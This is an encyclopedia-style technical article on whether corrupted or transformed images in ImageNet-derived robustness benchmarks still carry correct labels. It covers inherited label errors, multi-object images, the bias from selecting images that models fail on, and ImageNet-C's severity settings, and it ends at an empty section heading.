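# Label preservation in image corruption and transformation benchmarks

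## What it means for a changed image to keep its label

Image classification assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers compare computer models on benchmarks, which are shared collections of pictures that people have already labeled with the correct categories. The builders of a robustness benchmark alter such pictures, for example by adding noise or fog, cropping them, or changing their artistic style, and count how often models still give the original labels. This count measures the models only if the changes meet the condition of label preservation, which means that the source label (the one the dataset gave the original photograph) is still correct for the changed image.

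The label hardly needs checking after a mild change, since a photograph of a dog with a little added grain still shows a dog. But benchmarks also contain changes strong enough to erase the dog, and some that replace it with something else.

### One photograph, one label

Robustness benchmarks are usually built from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that became the standard test of image classification through a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. Each photograph in the competition has one label, drawn from 1,000 classes that range from everyday objects to 120 breeds of dog. The organisers took these classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. About 1.2 million photographs are used for training. Another 50,000 form the validation set, with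 50 per class, and builders of robustness benchmarks usually alter these.

To find candidate images for a class, the organisers searched for its name and synonyms on image search engines, in several languages. They showed the results and a definition of the class to paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and asked whether each picture contained an object of that class. They told workers to say yes regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects in view. They added a picture to the dataset if a convincing majority of workers said yes. When the organisers checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set by hand, they found five errors.

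The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one proposed class, whereas a model has to choose among 1,000. A photograph of a cluttered desk may be labelled "computer mouse" because somebody searched for computer mice. Every worker who said yes was right, but "desk" is also an ImageNet class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues observed in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), an account of relabelling the whole validation set, that the choice of label in such pictures typically came from the search query and not from anything in the image.

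### Labels that come free

To test how well a model copes with fog, researchers can collect foggy photographs of all 1,000 classes and pay people to label them, or they can use an algorithm to add fog to photographs that already have labels. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici say in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) that synthetic benchmarks often stand in for natural ones because they are cheaper. Synthetic changes are also precisely defined and easy to apply to any image, as Taori, Dave and colleagues note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). And since each foggy picture can be compared with its clear original, a fall in accuracy cannot come from a different choice of subjects.

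Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions (algorithmic degradations such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression) at five severity levels to the ImageNet validation images, and kept the source label on all 3.75 million resulting images.

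Copying labels from the original images saves a benchmark builder the work of labelling the changed ones, but the copied labels get no review unless someone arranges it. By contrast, when Taori and colleagues studied unaltered photographs from new sources, they used only test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no large accuracy gap between the old test set and the new one.

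In a separate criticism of synthetic benchmarks, the same researchers found little or no transfer across 204 models from robustness on synthetic changes to robustness on natural ones. This problem of prediction would remain even if every label were right. Label preservation is a more basic issue because it determines whether the synthetic score measures robustness to the synthetic change at all.

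### The fixed-label assumption

Copying an image's label to its corrupted version assumes that the label is still correct. Let x be an image, y its label and f a classifier. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn from the dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions c, so the classifier's prediction for the corrupted image is compared with the original label.

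Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and answers does not. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, define it for a source distribution (here the clean images) and a target distribution (the corrupted ones). The distribution of images, P(X), differs between the two, while P(Y|X), the probability of each class given the image, is the same. They say the shift in datasets such as ImageNet-C is introduced by design. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) also explicitly assume that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same in *LAION-C*, a benchmark of six deliberately artificial distortions for models trained on web-scale data.

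Here g is the rule that gives the right answer for any picture. Covariate shift requires that the same g hold for clean and changed images. Copying the labels also requires that g(c(x)) = g(x) for every photograph x and every change c in the benchmark. The right answer can change even though g stays the same. If a crop removes a bird and leaves the fence it sat on, g returns "fence" for the cropped image. A builder who still labels it "bird" has altered P(Y|X) through the labeling.

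For some pictures, g also has no single answer to return. Suppose heavy fog turns 50 photographs of goldfinches and 50 of house finches into the same grey smudge. With copied labels, the probability of "goldfinch" given the smudge is one half, whereas it was close to 1 for each clear photograph of a goldfinch. No classifier can get more than half of these pictures right, and its errors on the rest are not evidence about its robustness.

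Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does, and they describe the severity of their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". They adjust for the unequal difficulty in their scoring formula but leave the labels unchanged.

### How a photograph of a small bird loses its label

An imagined validation photograph labeled "goldfinch, *Carduelis carduelis*" shows a small bird on a twig, with a birdhouse some way behind it.

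The label may have been wrong before anyone altered the picture. *Carduelis carduelis* is a species of Europe, Africa and Asia. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), 20 experts reviewed the 13,450 validation images of wild animals and rejected 90% of the labels in this class (45 of 50). Most of the rejected pictures show the American goldfinch, *Spinus tristis*. A worker with no training in ornithology who was shown a yellow bird and the word "goldfinch" could reasonably have said yes. The error rate for this class is extreme, compared with 7% for birds as a whole and 12.3% for all wild animals. But if the bird in our photograph is American, all 75 corrupted versions in ImageNet-C repeat the mistake. Volkov and colleagues therefore list ImageNet-C among the benchmarks that directly inherit ImageNet's annotation noise.

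A model's errors cannot show whether a label is wrong, because the model is marked wrong both when it fails on a hard image and when it contradicts a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the overlap on the unaltered validation set. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one comparison got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

If the bird really is *Carduelis carduelis*, adding fog first hides its fine markings, the red face and the yellow bar on the wing. A person can still see a small bird, which would be enough if the task had a single class for birds. But ImageNet has separate classes for the goldfinch, house finch, brambling and junco, so seeing a small bird is not enough to identify the class. More fog hides the bird itself. The label still correctly records what was photographed, but nothing visible favours it over the other bird classes.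 Some original photographs already have this problem. The experts who worked with Luccioni and Rolnick found 2.2% of the wild-animal images too blurry or too poor for reliable identification.

A change can also leave a clear picture with a different correct label. For example, a crop can remove the goldfinch from the photograph and leave only the birdhouse, which has its own ImageNet class. One could argue that both labels were correct for the full photograph and the dataset recorded only one, but after the crop only the unrecorded label is correct. An image generator can also change the correct label without cropping. When prompted to vary the plumage, it may turn the goldfinch into a convincing house finch, and a model that answers "house finch" is then marked wrong.

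In all three situations the photograph is an invalid item, a test image whose recorded label is wrong, can no longer be determined from the image, or is only one of several right answers. Correcting a wrong source label once also corrects it for every mildly changed version of the photograph. The fogged bird requires either a limit on severity or the option of an answer such as "cannot tell". For the cropped photograph, somebody has to look at the result and give it a new label.

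### Three tests of whether a label survived

Deciding whether a changed image keeps its label requires a test. Researchers have used at least three, without always saying which, and these tests give the same result for most images.

Under the most familiar test, the recognition test, a changed image keeps its label if people can still recognise the object. To make this exact, researchers must decide who the people are, how long they look, which classes they choose from and what level of accuracy counts as recognition. A birdwatcher given a minute and a student given two seconds are likely to disagree about the fogged finch. Most of the experiments use a forced-choice task, in which a person must pick one category from a fixed list even when unsure. The length of the list and the similarity of its categories both matter, because a blind guess among 16 categories is right one time in 16, and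 telling a bird from a boat requires far less detail than telling a goldfinch from a house finch.

The information test requires that the changed image still carry enough information to determine the class, whether or not a human could extract it. In the notation above, P(Y|c(X)) must still be concentrated on one class. The smudge shared by the two finches fails because no procedure could tell which bird it came from. In practice, researchers train a model on images with the same change and measure its accuracy on new ones. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but low accuracy may only mean that the model was poorly trained. The information can also come from anywhere in the image. If goldfinches in a dataset usually perch on thistles, a visible thistle may reveal the class even when the bird is gone.

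The same-answer test requires the benchmark's question to have the same right answer for the changed image as for the original. The cropped photograph fails this test when the question is "What is the main object in this picture?", even though a person can see everything in it clearly. It would pass if the question were "What did the original photograph show?" A model could even answer that correctly by learning that birdhouses tend to appear with goldfinches, though few people would call that recognising a goldfinch.

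If people can recognize the object in a changed image, the information needed to identify it is normally still present. But that information can also be present when people can't recognize the object, and Li and colleagues report a case with figures for both recognition and the information present. One of their six distortions, Geometric Shapes, scatters squares, circles, stars and other shapes over a photograph. The lowest level uses 150 shapes, which they estimate cover about 62% of the object, and the highest uses 1,000, which cover about 93%. The photographs come from the ImageNet validation set but are sorted into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair. The researchers manually removed any picture that contained objects from two classes, so wrong or ambiguous source labels should have little effect.

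In the laboratory experiment, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. On Geometric Shapes, the average participant was right 34.3% of the time across all levels, and the best reached 40.4%. If people guessed at random whenever they recognised nothing, they recognised the object in about 30% of the pictures, so most pictures did not keep their labels by the recognition test.

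To test whether their distortions had destroyed the information needed to classify the images, the researchers also fine-tuned a large pretrained network on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. Its accuracy on Geometric Shapes rose from 64.4% to 89.8%, so roughly nine in ten labels survived by the information test. If the pictures that people saw were typical, more than half of the images keep their label by this test but lose it by the test of human recognition.

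The two figures come from unequal conditions. The model was trained on these distortions, but the experimenters deliberately left them out of the participants' warm-up. People with as much practice might score above 34.3%. Li and colleagues also think the trained model probably relied on "un-human-like" features, and elsewhere they suggest that models use the background visible between the obstructions. Whether recognition based on such cues should count is part of a wider dispute about the human standard.

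The same-answer test gives no clear result for these pictures. The shapes lie on top of the object without replacing it, so the answer to "which of the 16 is in this photograph?" is still "bird" when a thousand shapes are drawn over a bird. But if the question is what a viewer can properly conclude from the picture, the right answer at the highest level may often be "cannot tell", and none of the 16 icons represented that answer.

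## Label errors and multi-object images inherited from ImageNet

Some ImageNet images were mislabeled before anyone added noise or fog, so their corrupted versions inherit the wrong labels. Many other labels name only one of several objects in the picture. Researchers have counted both problems several times, using different criteria and getting different totals.

### Confirming a label without seeing the alternatives

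*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) traces many of ImageNet's label errors to the choice of labels before images. Each image's proposed label was the search term used to find it. Workers could reject that label but not replace it, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, but a worker who sees a Norwich terrier labeled "Norfolk terrier" has no reason to look closely at the ears, which distinguish the two breeds.

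To see how much the question itself mattered, Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same question about 10,000 validation images, with several candidate labels per image, each shown in isolation. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the recorded one. They often accepted as many as ten classes for an image that seemed to show a single object. Other workers, who saw the candidates side by side and had to choose one per object, selected far fewer. This may also explain why ImageNet's organisers found so few errors in their own check, since people who ask whether a recorded label looks plausible will tend to confirm it.

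Some classes also overlap, so that even a careful worker could not have chosen between them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives "tiger cat" as an example. WordNet defines it as a cat with a striped coat, which most people would call a tabby, and "tabby" is another ImageNet class. The web search also returned South American wildcats that go by the same name, and tigers, which have their own class. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified 57% of the "tiger cat" training images as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. "Laptop" and "notebook" are also separate classes. All 50 "canoe" validation images show kayaks.

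The same researchers found 29 pairs of validation images that are pixel-for-pixel identical but have different labels. A classifier that always gives identical images the same answer must get at least one image in each pair wrong.

The collectors told workers to ignore clutter, so pictures with objects from several classes also entered the dataset. This is almost unavoidable for some classes, since a photograph of a sports car nearly always shows a car wheel, and most computer keyboards have a space bar. All four are ImageNet classes, but each photograph has only one label.

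### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. The researchers trained seven annotators and gave them the classes in 97 related groups, so that whoever labelled one kind of terrier also labelled the others. Before starting on a group, an annotator looked through the pictures in each class, consulted references such as the wildlife site iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition that fitted the pictures. The annotator then drew a box around each object from any of the 1,000 classes and named it. Two models suggested boxes and likely classes, which annotators could ignore.

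At first the researchers asked annotators for every visible object. They zoomed in on things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context, and the result depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers then changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing.

They also added a second pass, still under way at publication, in which annotators recheck each image against the answers of multimodal language models, which take both images and text. The idea came from a trial on part of the dataset, reported by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. On difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, annotators who looked again adopted or added the model's answer about half the time, so many errors had remained even though the labels came from trained people with good tools.

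The counts for the full validation set are as follows.

| What the annotators saw | Recorded label is among the classes present | Recorded label is not |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several ImageNet classes | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| No ImageNet class | – | 1,886 |

The last column totals 6,036 images with a wrong label, about 12% of the set. This includes the 1,886 images (3.8%) that contain no object from any ImageNet class. The set has 16,666 multi-label images (33.3%), for which more than one class is correct. A few of these show only one object with several correct names, such as a wool cardigan. That leaves 57% of the images with exactly one ImageNet class and the right label.

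The counts are probably least reliable for wildlife classes, because the annotators were not wildlife experts. In their 2024 study, Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel four classes of weasel-like animals. Only one of the 50 images in the "black-footed ferret" class showed a black-footed ferret. Most of the rest showed domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class.

The corrected labels raised the scores of some models much more than others. On the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 71.0% to 77.0% for Qwen3-VL, both multimodal language models. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 percentage points. The strongest of them, EVA-02, went from 91.33% to 91.38%.

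In the 2026 trial, which covered 625 classes, EVA-02 scored 90.1% with the old labels and 90.0% with the new ones, but only 84.4% of its answers were right under both. It lost credit on nearly 6% of the images and gained it on about as many. Part of the gain was automatic, because the researchers accepted any answer for a picture with no ImageNet object. The model probably lost credit because the training labels contain the same mistakes as the validation labels, so a model that has learned to call some tigers "tiger cat" earns points for it until the validation labels are corrected.

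In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had already reported signs of such learning. Most pictures in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the recorded one about 30% of the time, but two of the strongest models of the day matched it 71% of the time. Since the picture gives no reason to prefer one correct label to another, the models must have learned some pattern in how the data was collected.

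### Why the earlier counts were different

At least four groups re-annotated parts of the validation set before ReImageNet. Beyer and colleagues called their labels ReaL, short for "reassessed labels". Tsipras and colleagues re-annotated the 10,000 images in their experiment. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), Shankar and colleagues had three experts review the predictions of 70 models, and Northcutt and colleagues had crowd workers review images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. By Volkov and colleagues' count, all four groups found a smaller share of multi-label images than ReImageNet did.

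| Re-annotation | Images covered | Multi-label images |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 (flagged as suspicious) | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000 (24,889 shown to raters) | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 33.3% |

For ReaL and the two counts from the same year below it in the table, raters judged only labels that models had proposed. A classifier trained to give one answer tends to name a conspicuous object, so raters weren't asked about many of the others. Beyer and colleagues also skipped every image on which all their models agreed with the original label. These images made up half the validation set and kept a single label however many objects they contained. About 29% of the images that raters did see ended up with several labels or with a class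 that has a synonym in the class list.

Vasudevan and colleagues found the missing labels by accident when they examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong 2022 model made on Shankar and colleagues' images. In 221 cases, the model gave an answer that no earlier model had given for that image, so the experts had never considered it. A new panel decided that in 140 of these cases the answer was correct or the recorded label was wrong.

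ReImageNet's annotators could name an object whether or not a model had suggested it. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate of multi-object images to the early period in which they asked annotators for every visible object. The one-third figure therefore depends on the annotation instructions, and a stricter definition of "noticeable" would lower it.

The estimates of wrong labels do not rise in the same order. Northcutt and colleagues estimated 5.83%, which is low partly because they could count only errors that the algorithm flagged. Guo puts the figure at 15.7% based on ReaL and 11.1% based on ReImageNet, after excluding images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about and merging duplicate classes. ReaL's raters rejected every proposed class for 6% of images, and the labels of all these images count as wrong.

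The two sets of labels also differ on which images are mislabeled. Of the 48,912 images in Guo's comparison, 3,008 are mislabeled under both sets and 9,858 under at least one, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. ReImageNet's 12% is the best single estimate because its annotators examined every image and had the most freedom to say what was in it.

### Seventy-five copies of one mistake

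ImageNet-C contains 75 versions of each validation photograph. With an error rate of 12%, 6,000 of the 50,000 source labels are wrong. Copying them to every version produces 6,000 × 75 = 450,000 invalid items, which is still 12% of the 3.75 million total.

Checking the inherited labels of all 3.75 million items would reveal no more about ImageNet's error rate than checking the 50,000 source images. If the dataset labels a tiger "tiger cat", a model that answers "tiger" for all 75 versions is marked wrong 75 times because of one web search. If the scores of copies of the same photograph have an average correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is 1 + 74ρ times what it would be for independent items. A wrong source label is wrong on all 75 copies, so for label errors ρ is 1 and the variance is 75 times as large. A model's answers vary from copy to copy, so for accuracy ρ is somewhere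 below 1, but treating the items as independent would still make the margin of error look too small.

### What the comparison with clean accuracy removes

Researchers often report the drop in a model's accuracy from clean to corrupted images. Taking this difference cancels some of the effect of label errors. If a model's answer disagrees with a wrong label both before and after corruption, the image raises both error rates equally and doesn't change the difference.

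Guo's counts allow an estimate of how much wrong labels add to the error rate of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. The model fails to give the recorded label for about 59% of the 6,000 wrongly labelled validation images. That is roughly 3,500 errors, or 7 percentage points of its error rate on clean photographs. If the model still doesn't give the recorded labels for these images when fog is added, those 7 points cancel when the clean error rate is subtracted from the foggy one.

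On the other roughly 2,500 images, ResNet-50's answer matches the dataset's incorrect label. If fog changes that answer, the benchmark counts the new one as an error, even when it is correct. These images could add as many as 5 percentage points to the measured drop in accuracy. Also, a constant error cancels only when one score is subtracted from another, whereas ImageNet-C's summary score, the mean corruption error, divides a model's errors by those of an older model.

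Multi-label images can distort robustness scores even when the recorded label is right. ImageNet has separate classes for "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the Prussian army, and "military uniform". A photograph of a soldier wearing both might be labelled "pickelhaube", and a model might predict that class correctly on the clean image. Strong blur can hide the helmet but leave the shape and colour of the uniform visible. If the model then predicts "military uniform", it correctly describes what is still visible, but the benchmark counts an error. Because the model made no error on the clean photograph to offset this one, the whole change appears as a lack of robustness.

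In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images that Tsipras and colleagues found (6.5% of their full sample), most annotators named something other than the recorded label as the main object. Models still predicted the recorded label for these images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random, so their accuracy can fall when a corruption hides the less prominent object. If the same share holds for the full validation set, it contains about 3,250 such images. For every 500 of them on which blur makes a model switch from the recorded object to the more prominent one, the model's measured accuracy would fall by another percentage point.

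One remedy for multi-object images is to accept any class that is present, in clean and corrupted images alike. This works well on clean photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found that models score about 10 points lower on multi-object images than on others, and that the gap nearly disappears when naming any object in the image counts as correct. It works less well on corrupted images, because the available lists of classes record what annotators saw in the clear photograph. Under strong blur, a model would still get credit for "pickelhaube" when the helmet is no longer visible and the model has guessed it from the uniform. The list of accepted classes would therefore have to shrink as the corruption gets stronger.

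### New photographs with ImageNet's classes

Other robustness tests use new images and take only the list of classes from ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six of these tests without relabelling any images. They took two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept the images on which both gave the same answer. This shared answer differs from the corrected label in 2% to 5% of cases on ImageNet itself, depending on which classes are included, and from the recorded label in 5% to 15% of cases on the six derived sets. The researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels. They therefore estimate at least 433 errors among the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier model got wrong), 2,861 among the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, and 456 among the 30,000 artworks and other renditions of ImageNet-R.

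These are minimum figures only if the two models are as reliable on drawings and odd photographs as on ordinary photographs. If the models share more mistakes on harder pictures, some of the excess comes from those mistakes. Volkov and colleagues also conclude that the derived sets have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate. But the ImageNet figure in that ratio comes from a comparison with corrected labels, so the ratio does not show that the derived sets are worse than ImageNet was before the correction.

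### Keeping the pictures that models get wrong

The way images were selected for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard adds a further risk of label errors. ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified under ten different crops. ImageNet-Hard consists of images from seven existing datasets that CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Both selection methods were meant to find hard images, but a correct prediction also counts as an error when the label is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, keeping only the images that models get wrong can therefore raise the proportion that are mislabelled.

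Let W mean that an image's label is wrong, and F that the model's answer differs from the label. Then

P(W | F) = P(F | W) P(W) / [P(F | W) P(W) + P(F | not W) P(not W)].

In Guo's data, 11.1% of the validation labels are wrong. ResNet-50's answer differs from the label for 59% of the wrongly labelled images and 19% of the correctly labelled ones. Wrongly labelled images therefore make up 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.171), or about 28%, of the images where its answer differs from the label. Keeping only those images makes label errors two and a half times as common as in the full validation data.

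In November 2026, Guo replayed several selection rules on the ImageNet validation set, where the wrong labels are known. The two middle columns are derived from Guo's counts.

| Images kept | Share of wrongly labelled images kept | Share of correctly labelled images kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 fails | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |
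| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 16% | 1.7% | 54% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, on its 200 classes | 8.5% | 1.9% | 24% |

A stricter rule discards both correctly and wrongly labelled images, but it discards the correctly labelled ones faster, because a hard picture is removed if even one model classifies it correctly. Each time the number of remaining images halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. ImageNet-A's rule has a milder effect. The model could choose among only 200 classes, which makes the rule look strict without making it more selective for errors. The rule still raised the share of wrong labels from 6.5% in those classes to 24%.

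These replays test only the rules, but the benchmarks' builders also removed bad images by hand, so Guo audited the finished benchmarks too. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from the ImageNet validation set, so ReImageNet's labels apply directly to those images. Of 5,464 such images, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. The rate is 28% for the corrupted copies in this set. The builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that errors remained in 14.7%.

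ImageNet-A had a much lower rate of label errors. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, judged 10% of the labels wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%), which is no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The automatic selection had concentrated label errors, but the builders then asked people to pick out clear pictures of a single object, which probably removed most of them. The evidence is thin, because the annotator reached a decision on only 140 of 200 images, marking the rest as unclear, and missed 29% of the wrong labels in a check on images with known answers.

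Correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels changes the best model's score less than you would expect from the error rate. Adding ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers raises that model's accuracy on the ImageNet half from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the model still gets credit for matching wrong labels. When Guo accepted only classes that are in the picture, and left out pictures with none, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The ranking of models hardly changed.

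Some ImageNet images are hard to classify even when their labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. Models not used in the selection scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, still far below their 79% average on the full validation set.

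ImageNet-C keeps every validation photograph, so its construction did not concentrate label errors in this way, but inspecting only a model's failures on it does. For light corruptions, the share of wrong labels among those failures should be close to the share among failures on clean photographs, which in Guo's data rises from 18% for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, to 42% for the most accurate of the 66 models. Heavy corruption lowers this share. If severe noise makes a model fail on 80% of the correctly labelled images and 90% of the wrongly labelled ones, by Bayes' theorem the share is 12%, barely above the share in the full validation set. Most failures at that strength occur on photographs whose source label was right, and it remains unclear whether the object is still visible in them.

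## How ImageNet-C sets its severity levels

ImageNet-C defines each severity level by a number in its code. Level 5 of Gaussian noise, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.38 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The same number applies to every image, so the noise may hide a small, distant goldfinch but leave a bus that fills the frame easy to see.

### From photograph to stored file

Hendrycks and Dietterich resized each validation photograph and cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. Each pixel in the crop has three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Most of the corruption functions divide these values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. They then change the values by an amount that depends on a preset parameter, set anything below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit, and multiply by 255.

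The researchers saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so, as they acknowledge, a picture with Gaussian noise is also slightly corrupted by compression. In the dataset's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness* reproduces, they strongly prefer that others test on the stored files rather than rerun the code, because fresh random noise would give everyone slightly different images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) applied corruptions in memory without saving the images first, and they warn that this affects results, especially for corruptions made of fine detail.

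The settings for five of the 15 corruptions are below. They come from YAMLE, a machine-learning toolkit that contains an adapted copy of the released code.

| Corruption | Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the noise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur | Disk radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
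| Defocus blur | Smoothing of the disk's edge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | Share of the contrast kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Fog | Thickness | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog | Decay of the fog's fine detail | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Pixelation | Width of the shrunken image as a share of the original | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

### Gaussian noise on one pixel

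For Gaussian noise, the code adds a separate random number to every colour value in the picture. The numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and the severity level sets the standard deviation.

A dark pixel might have a red value of 51, which is 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the random draw is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, the new value at level 1 is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.32, or about 82 out of 255, so the pixel is still fairly dark. At level 5 it is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.38 = 0.77, or about 196, and the pixel is bright. If the draw is one standard deviation below zero, the new value is 0.12 at level 1 and −0.18 at level 5, and the code replaces the negative value with 0. About 30% of the values that start at 0.2 end up at 0 at level 5, compared with fewer than 1% at level 1.

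The noise obscures an image less than its size at each pixel suggests, because people recognise objects from many pixels together. When brightness is averaged over an area of n pixels, the random numbers partly cancel, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the setting in the table. If the area's average brightness differs from that of its surroundings by d, the difference is d√n/σ times the standard deviation of the noise.

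Suppose the bar on a goldfinch's wing covers 16 pixels and is 0.1 brighter than the feathers around it. The ratio is 0.1 × 4 / 0.08 = 5 at level 1, so the bar is visible. At level 5 it is about 1, and random specks of the same size are as noticeable as the bar. But if the whole bird covers 3,600 pixels and differs from the background by the same 0.1, its ratio at level 5 is still about 16. The strongest noise can therefore leave an obvious bird whose species nobody can tell. (The calculation ignores the limits at 0 and 1, and assumes that a viewer averages over the whole area, which people probably do imperfectly.)

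### Blur, pixelation, contrast and fog

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disk around it. The disk's radius increases from 3 pixels at level 1, where it covers about 29 pixels, to 10 at level 5, where it covers about 317. A second parameter slightly softens the disk's edge. Details much smaller than the disk blend into their surroundings, and in a photo of a small bird, these may include the head.

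Pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again without restoring the detail. At level 5 the shrunken picture is 56 pixels wide, so each of its pixels becomes a 4-by-4 block in the final image. A bird 200 pixels across is still 50 blocks wide, but one 20 pixels across is only five blocks wide.

The contrast corruption moves each value x towards the average μ of its colour channel, so that x becomes μ + c(x − μ), where c is the parameter. Dividing by c could in principle undo this, but the stored file makes that harder because it holds only whole-number brightness steps. At level 5 the full range of 255 steps shrinks to about 13, and two tones fewer than 20 steps apart can end up with the same stored value. A black crow will still stand out against a white sky, but a brown bird on brown leaves may not be distinguishable. Later processing cannot restore a difference that rounding has removed.

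Fog is the most complicated of the five. The code generates a random cloud pattern F, with values from 0 to 1, using the diamond-square algorithm (a method for drawing natural-looking terrain, which starts with large random variations and fills in smaller ones). It multiplies the pattern by the thickness a, adds it to the photograph and darkens the sum to compensate:

new value = (x + aF) × m / (m + a),

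where m is the brightest value in the photograph. If m is 1, differences within the photograph shrink to 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40% of their size at level 1 and to 25% at level 5. At level 5 the cloud pattern can also add up to 0.75 to any pixel, three times the range that the photograph itself still has. The second parameter controls how quickly the random variation fades at smaller scales. It falls as the levels rise, so the fog becomes rougher and harder to tell apart from real texture.

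### What the builders said about strength

Hendrycks and Dietterich give each corruption five severity levels because real corruptions vary in intensity. They illustrate the range with a picture of a frog under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values, and describe the noise as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". They give no rule for choosing the parameter values, and they report no experiment in which people tried to name the objects in the corrupted images, either to set the levels or to validate them afterwards.

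Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that snow, blur, pixelation and new combinations of these do not confuse people, who "can easily deal with new Instagram filters". They use this to justify a rule that researchers should not train models on the benchmark's corruptions, since models, like people, should be able to handle corruptions they have not practiced on.

This argument about novelty is plausible, but it does not settle the question of strength. Filters are designed to produce attractive pictures, whereas ImageNet-C's contrast corruption removes 95% of the contrast at level 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite experiments in which people beat neural networks on noisy and blurred images, but those experiments came before ImageNet-C and so could not test its settings.

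The gap matters for one of their conclusions. They found that newer classifiers lost about as much accuracy under corruption as AlexNet did, and called these models "decidedly subhuman". That may well be true at the lower severity levels, but at the higher ones it depends on how much accuracy people lose on the same pictures, which others measured later.

The ImageNet-C paper's remark about fog and brightness shows that its authors knew the levels were uneven. Dividing each model's errors by AlexNet's adjusts for how hard a corruption is for AlexNet, but an image that AlexNet gets wrong may be easy for a person to recognize or impossible for anyone.

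### Why level 5 has no fixed meaning

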